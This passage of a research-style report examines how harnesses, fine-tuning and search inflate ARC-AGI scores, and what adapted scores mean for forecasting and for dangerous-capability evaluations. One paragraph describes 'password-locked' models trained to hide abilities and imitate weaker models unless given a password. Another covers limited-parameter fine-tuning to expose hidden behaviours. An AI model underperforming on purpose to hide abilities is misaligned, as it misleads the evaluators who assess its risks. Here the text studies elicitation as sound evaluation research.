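The main experiment of Lenton and colleagues shows how far practice on some ARC puzzles carries over to others. A system works through 200 instances of 25 public tasks, which keep returning with new grids. Each demonstration it requests and each wrong answer costs one point, while failing an instance costs 16. The researchers then freeze the system and give it 100 tasks that it hasn't met. If *U* is what it spends on these and *U*₀ is what the same system spends with its memory wiped, the share saved is

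*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀.

Systems that kept notes or programs saved little or nothing on the new tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar weakness. When a model kept updating its memory on one family of ARC tasks, its notes came to fit those particular puzzles instead of capturing the strategy behind them.

Training the weights worked better. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B during the stream to imitate a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash. This saved 29% on the new tasks and raised the number solved from 18 to between 47 and 52. Part of the gain came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 without it. The rest seems to have come from getting better at ARC. On a hidden test set, the whole gain would have looked like progress on unfamiliar puzzles, although it came from practice on other ARC puzzles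 and from imitating a stronger model.

The results come mostly from small models on the easiest version of ARC. They are still relevant to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, because a model can score well on individual puzzles while learning little from 200 of them that would help it solve the next one.

### Stating a rule and testing it

ARC-AGI-3 records every move, so researchers can also see whether a model tests its ideas. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a version of the Duck harness. The model stated a rule in all 50 plays that had stopped before completing a level. It tested the rule properly before relying on it in 11 plays, partly in 25 and not at all in 14. In one play of the game cd82, the model finished a level and took this as proof that its whole table of how paint pours was correct, although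 the winning plan had never used a pour from the left.

These counts are uncertain. AI agents read the plays, and for 32 of them, the first reading found proper tests in eight while a second found them in 21. The sample also contains only failed plays, and a model can fail through bad luck rather than lack of ability. When the researchers restarted four failed plays from an earlier point and gave the model no help, it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts.

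Aioanei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 736 replies that contained checks. The fine-tuned model checked 82% of its stated rules against the game record, up from 18%, but it completed only 55 levels on 30 other games, down from 141. Its replies were more than three times as long, and both versions had the same time limit. They ran each version only once, but the result shows that reasoning can look more scientific without leading to better play.

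So a model can finish a level with a poor understanding of the game. Scoring near 100% this way is much harder, because later levels build on earlier ones and count for more. Astra's score is therefore better evidence that it understood the games than completing any single level would be.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o3-preview on public ARC tasks, but the o3 it later released differed in too many other ways for a comparison of the two models to show how much that training had raised o3-preview's scores.

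In January 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation could not tell whether Gemini 3's exposure to ARC was deliberate, even though the foundation works with developers to verify their scores. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all begun reporting ARC results in the documents that accompany their models, which gives them a reason to prepare for the test. Winners of the 2025 ARC contest published their code, so outsiders can examine their methods, but the code doesn't reveal everything that developers trained the underlying models on.

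The foundation wants its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. It can control the harness, but it relies on developers for information about training. It would help most if developers disclosed whether they trained on public ARC tasks or on generated puzzles and games like them, roughly how many they used, and how a copy of the model trained without them scored.

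## What do heavily adapted scores say about what a model can do?

A model's plain score, its result with a standard prompt and no further work, is a lower bound on its ability. If a model solves 40% of a set of unpublished puzzles, it can solve at least those, apart from a few lucky guesses. Its failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have run out of tokens, lost its notes or put the answer in the wrong format. When OpenAI changed two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled, though its weights stayed the same.

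Write *s*(*M*, *a*) for the score of model *M* with adaptation *a*. What the model can do within a budget *B* is then

ability(*M*, *B*) = the highest *s*(*M*, *a*) over all adaptations *a* that cost at most *B*.

Neither the plain score nor one team's adapted score can exceed this maximum, and another team might find a better adaptation. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 25.00% on ARC-AGI-2 in Nguyen and Trinh's first serious run and 87.22% in Frieder's system, on the same hardware. Any claim about ability also needs to include the budget. A network with 76 million parameters reached 35.69% after training from scratch, so even random weights would count as having some ability if the budget included enough training.

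### When the score belongs to something else

Part of an adapted score can also come from the software around the model. One way to check is to remove the model. AlexNot, the program-search system by Case and Danger, contains no neural network and still scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.000035 per task. A language model inside elaborate software might therefore contribute very little to a similar score. Another check is to keep the software and change the model. Imbue's search scored 34.0%, 61.4% and 95.1% with three different models, and those differences must come from the models.

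Added training data can carry another model's knowledge, as when Li and colleagues trained a program-writing model on data that included puzzle descriptions from GPT-4. Engineers can also build their own knowledge of the test into a harness, which may then help on only part of the test. One harness greatly raised Opus 4.6's score on one ARC-AGI-3 game but did not help it on another.

Some evidence suggests that the gains from adaptation reflect the model. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared eighteen post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Separate runs on the same model largely improved results on the same rarely solved problems, but the correlation between the two models' gains was only 0.25. It should have been much higher if the problems themselves determined what improved. Both models are small, and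 it is unclear whether the result holds for search or harnesses.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on one benchmark may be much harder to gain than ten on another, so points are a poor unit for comparing adaptations. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement:

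1. Measure the plain score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure the score *p*\* of the same model with the adaptation.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a plain model would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Suppose each doubling of pretraining compute adds five percentage points on some test, and a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. Matching that gain with more pretraining would take three doublings, so the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is 2³ = 8.

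Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics, facts and dates. Toolformer's pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations and GPT-3's about 3.1 × 10²³, so the improvement on these tests was equivalent to multiplying pretraining computation by more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the pretraining. On translation, the tools brought no significant improvement, so the equivalent multiplier was about 1.

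Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but made such estimates from other researchers' results. Several of the techniques resemble those that contestants later used on ARC:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | about 2 to over 26 | none | 5–50 times |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
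| A trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches over and tests its own code | over 10 on programming | none | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked programs | over 22 on programming | 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques raised scores by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. However, a very large gain may only mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on that test, and ARC-AGI-1 is an extreme case. Without added engineering, OpenAI's models improved by only five points while developers scaled up pretraining more than 10,000-fold. Greenblatt's method then added 38 points. At the earlier rate, a model without it would have needed 10,000^(38/5), or about 10³⁰, times as much compute to match that gain. This figure is so large because pretraining barely raised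 ARC-AGI-1 scores, so it is not a sensible measure of the method's value.

The gain also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute and warns that a single multiplier can mislead. Davidson and colleagues had already found that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, but that it helped a newer set of models less.

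*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much extra pretraining compute would match the gain from turning a general model into a reasoning model. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models. By that curve, an ordinary model would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, and reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. These figures assume that each reasoning model was built from a particular earlier model, which the companies have not confirmed.

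*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that more computing power and better training methods were together increasing effective pretraining compute more than tenfold a year, and that Anthropic informally estimated a further factor of three from post-training improvements. At tenfold a year, the 5- to 30-fold gains that Epoch AI calls typical of the techniques in the 2023 survey would put an adapted model about 8 to 18 months ahead of unadapted ones.

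### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may teach a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls this distinction essential for evaluating what models can do and develops a formal framework for it. The amount of training data is a rough guide to which has happened. Twenty solved physics problems are too few to teach much physics, so if training on them raises a model's score from 20% to 70%, most of the physics must already have been in its weights. NVARC trained its model on 3.2 million puzzles, which could have taught it a good deal.

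In 2024, Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested whether training could recover abilities they had deliberately hidden in models. They trained "password-locked" models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations. These results don't guarantee that a few examples will be enough in other cases, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that never became reliable.

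A newer method restricts the number of weights that training can change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a random fraction *p* of a model's parameters and comparing the result with fine-tuning all of them:

*R* = score after training a fraction *p* / score after training all parameters.

Suppose full fine-tuning brings a model to 80% on some behaviour and training 1% of its parameters brings it to 60%, so *R* is 60/80, or 0.75. If similar models believed to lack the behaviour have an *R* of only 0.2, the first model probably had it already. This comparison with control models matters because some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. The ARChitects' adapters were tiny compared with the matrices they corrected and still added 26 points on ARC-AGI-1, but without a control model this doesn't show that the base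 model already had the skill.

### How far adapted systems ran ahead on ARC

The 8 to 18 months estimated above can be compared with what happened on ARC-AGI-2. The table dates three adapted scores and the first plain models to match them:

| Adapted system | Score | Cost per task | Plain model | Score | Cost per task | Adapted system was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq, 5 December 2025 | 54% | $31 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 52.9% | $1.90 | 6 days ahead |
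| Land, 3 February 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 | under 4 weeks ahead |
| Chen, 2 November 2026 | 91.25% | about $0.42 or less | GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | 92.5% | not listed | 17 weeks behind |

The date listed for Poetiq is the day ARC Prize published the verified result. GPT-5.2 scored about one point lower, or roughly one task, and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% that same month.

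Land's result is dated by his paper, but he had assembled the final system in December, and counting from then would make his lead closer to two months. A cheap match came slightly later than the first one, in March, when GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% for less than $2 per task, according to AIGazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings*. Land's system also scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.40 per task, four points above GPT-5.2 Pro at almost the same price. Gemini 3 Deep Think passed that result in February too, with 96.0% at $7.17 per task.

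The table dates Yi-Chia Chen's winning contest entry by ARC Prize's submission deadline. Counting instead from the announcement of the results on 4 December, the entry was 21 weeks behind GPT-5.6. The two scores come from different hidden sets, which the designers matched for difficulty. The cost is an upper estimate based on ARC Prize's guide figure of $50 of computing for 120 tasks. NVARC's entry had cost only 20 cents per task under the same contest limits.

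Chen's system trailed the best commercial models, but it had to be small enough to run offline on four modest graphics processors. Every plain score above 91.25% on ARC Prize's list belongs to a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that outsiders can't download. Adaptation therefore brought an offline system to a level that no plain open model on the list had reached.

Two other cases had longer leads. Greenblatt scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1 in mid-2024, and no plain model beat that until o3-preview in December, about six months later. Even o3-preview wasn't entirely a plain model, because OpenAI had trained it on ARC tasks. Imbue reached 95.1% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026. Claude Opus 5, released in late July, scored about 95% at maximum effort, missing six of the same 120 tasks. Other models may have matched Imbue earlier.

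Systems that used the best available models held leads of six days to about six months, all shorter than the compute-equivalent estimates imply. This is probably because those estimates measure progress in pretraining, while ARC scores rose mainly through post-training, which improved much faster on this kind of task.

### Forecasting from adapted scores

The next generation of plain models matched Poetiq's December 2025 score of 54% six days later. The adapted score was therefore an accurate forecast, but six days' warning is of little practical use. Scores were also rising so fast in this period that almost any adapted score would soon have looked accurate too.

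Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested the idea more carefully. On some tests, models score at chance until their pretraining reaches a certain point, after which scores rise. Snell and colleagues described this with the formula

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text, which falls as models improve), *E* is the loss at which the score begins to rise, *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is the slope. Fine-tuning moved the threshold *E* towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. With *D* training examples, the threshold followed

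*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *k*, α and *C* are constants estimated from the data. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted this curve, and followed it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a prediction of how good a model must be to do the task without fine-tuning.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested its method on four benchmarks where stronger models had already succeeded. In some cases, fine-tuning predicted that success using only models trained with a quarter of the compute it required. Compute for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a factor of four is about 10 to 12 months of growth. This is good evidence that adaptation can preview what later models will do, although the benchmarks were much easier than ARC and the researchers already knew how much compute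 success required.

Their method also uses more information than a single adapted score, because it depends on how the score changes with the amount of adaptation. But Poetiq and Land each published a result for a finished system. A forecaster would learn more from a series of runs, such as Greenblatt's scores at different numbers of programs.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives another reason to forecast from models after adaptation. It compares the scores of pretrained-only models with the best scores that post-trained models reached at each level of compute. The best post-trained scores rose consistently with compute, but pretrained scores often did not, and some pretrained models scored lower than others that had used less compute. The gap between the two also differed by task, so adding a fixed number of points to a pretrained model's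 score would predict the adapted score poorly.

Predicting which individual problems a later model will solve is harder. Duan found that a larger model's success rate, the starting model's success rate and similar signals together explained only 24 to 30% of the predictable variation in gains from post-training. Results from models that had already been post-trained were better predictors. Adapting an old model may therefore predict a future model's total score fairly well, but predict poorly which problems that model will fail.

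### Safety tests run with little effort

When a test measures a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, a score obtained without adaptation can make a model seem safer than it is. GPT-5.5 officially scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, but it reached 41.2% on the easier public games when given a searchable log and tools for writing code. An evaluator who had seen only the official score would have badly underestimated the model.

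The evaluator also has to consider how other people might improve the model after its release. The fine-tuning in the 2023 survey typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so many people who could not train a frontier model can afford to improve one. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures while a model still scores below the level they consider dangerous.

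The ARC results show that the size of that buffer is hard to choose. Suppose a score of 50% would be dangerous. If adaptation adds 20 points, as Land's system did, protection should start at 30%. If it adds 38, as Greenblatt's did, protection should start at 12%. GPT-6 Astra gained 80 points at low effort from a different harness, and to cover that gain, protection would have to start below 0%. Seriously trying to raise the score is therefore more informative than guessing how much someone else could raise it.

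METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines in 2024 for drawing out a model's abilities during testing. It asks evaluators to check failed runs for "spurious" failures, such as refusals or badly formatted commands, that a modest amount of further work could fix. Several failures on ARC were of this kind. For example, Qwen3.8-27B returned empty answers until Nguyen and Trinh blocked its misplaced end-of-turn marker.

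Unlimited effort could overstate what most attackers can do, because the result might depend on expertise that few of them have. The budget *B* should match the resources of the attackers of concern. For a model that anyone can download, this could mean a skilled team with months to spare and the freedom to retrain the weights. For a model available only through a company's servers, it could mean one person with prompts, tools and whatever fine-tuning the company allows.

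### Does adaptation preview progress on every kind of task?

Poetiq's loop and Frieder's agents could test their programs against a puzzle's demonstration pairs, but many useful tasks have no comparable check. The Decoder reports that one observer raised a similar objection, that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real problems. Poetiq did show that its loop could move from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 without any training or adjustments for the new model, but that result doesn't show whether the loop would work on other tasks.

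Others expect developers to absorb good adaptations into their products. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize expected general refinement methods to move "behind the API" of commercial systems, where users would regard them as part of the plain model. But it expected the highest accuracy on particular tasks to keep depending on specialised knowledge and on checkers built for those tasks. In an August 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued that systems in which several agents cooperate through elaborate prompts would not last, because developers would train future agents to work together.

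Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with their predecessors gives both sides some support. Scores improved on about 90% of the benchmarks, usually by more than five percentage points, so the benefits extended beyond a few mathematics tests. But the gains were much larger in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, than in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph. One exception was a test of open-ended creative answers, on which several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 even though it probably had more training compute.

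Search and reinforcement learning both need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. On a task with checkable answers, engineers can use the checker to adapt today's model, and developers can use it to train the next one. This would explain why plain models so quickly matched Poetiq and Land. Where no checker exists, an adapted score is a less reliable preview of what the next model can do, because its developers may have no comparable way to train for the task. Epoch AI cautions that most benchmarks consist of closed questions with checkable answers, so improvements across many of them may overstate progress on work that is harder to grade.
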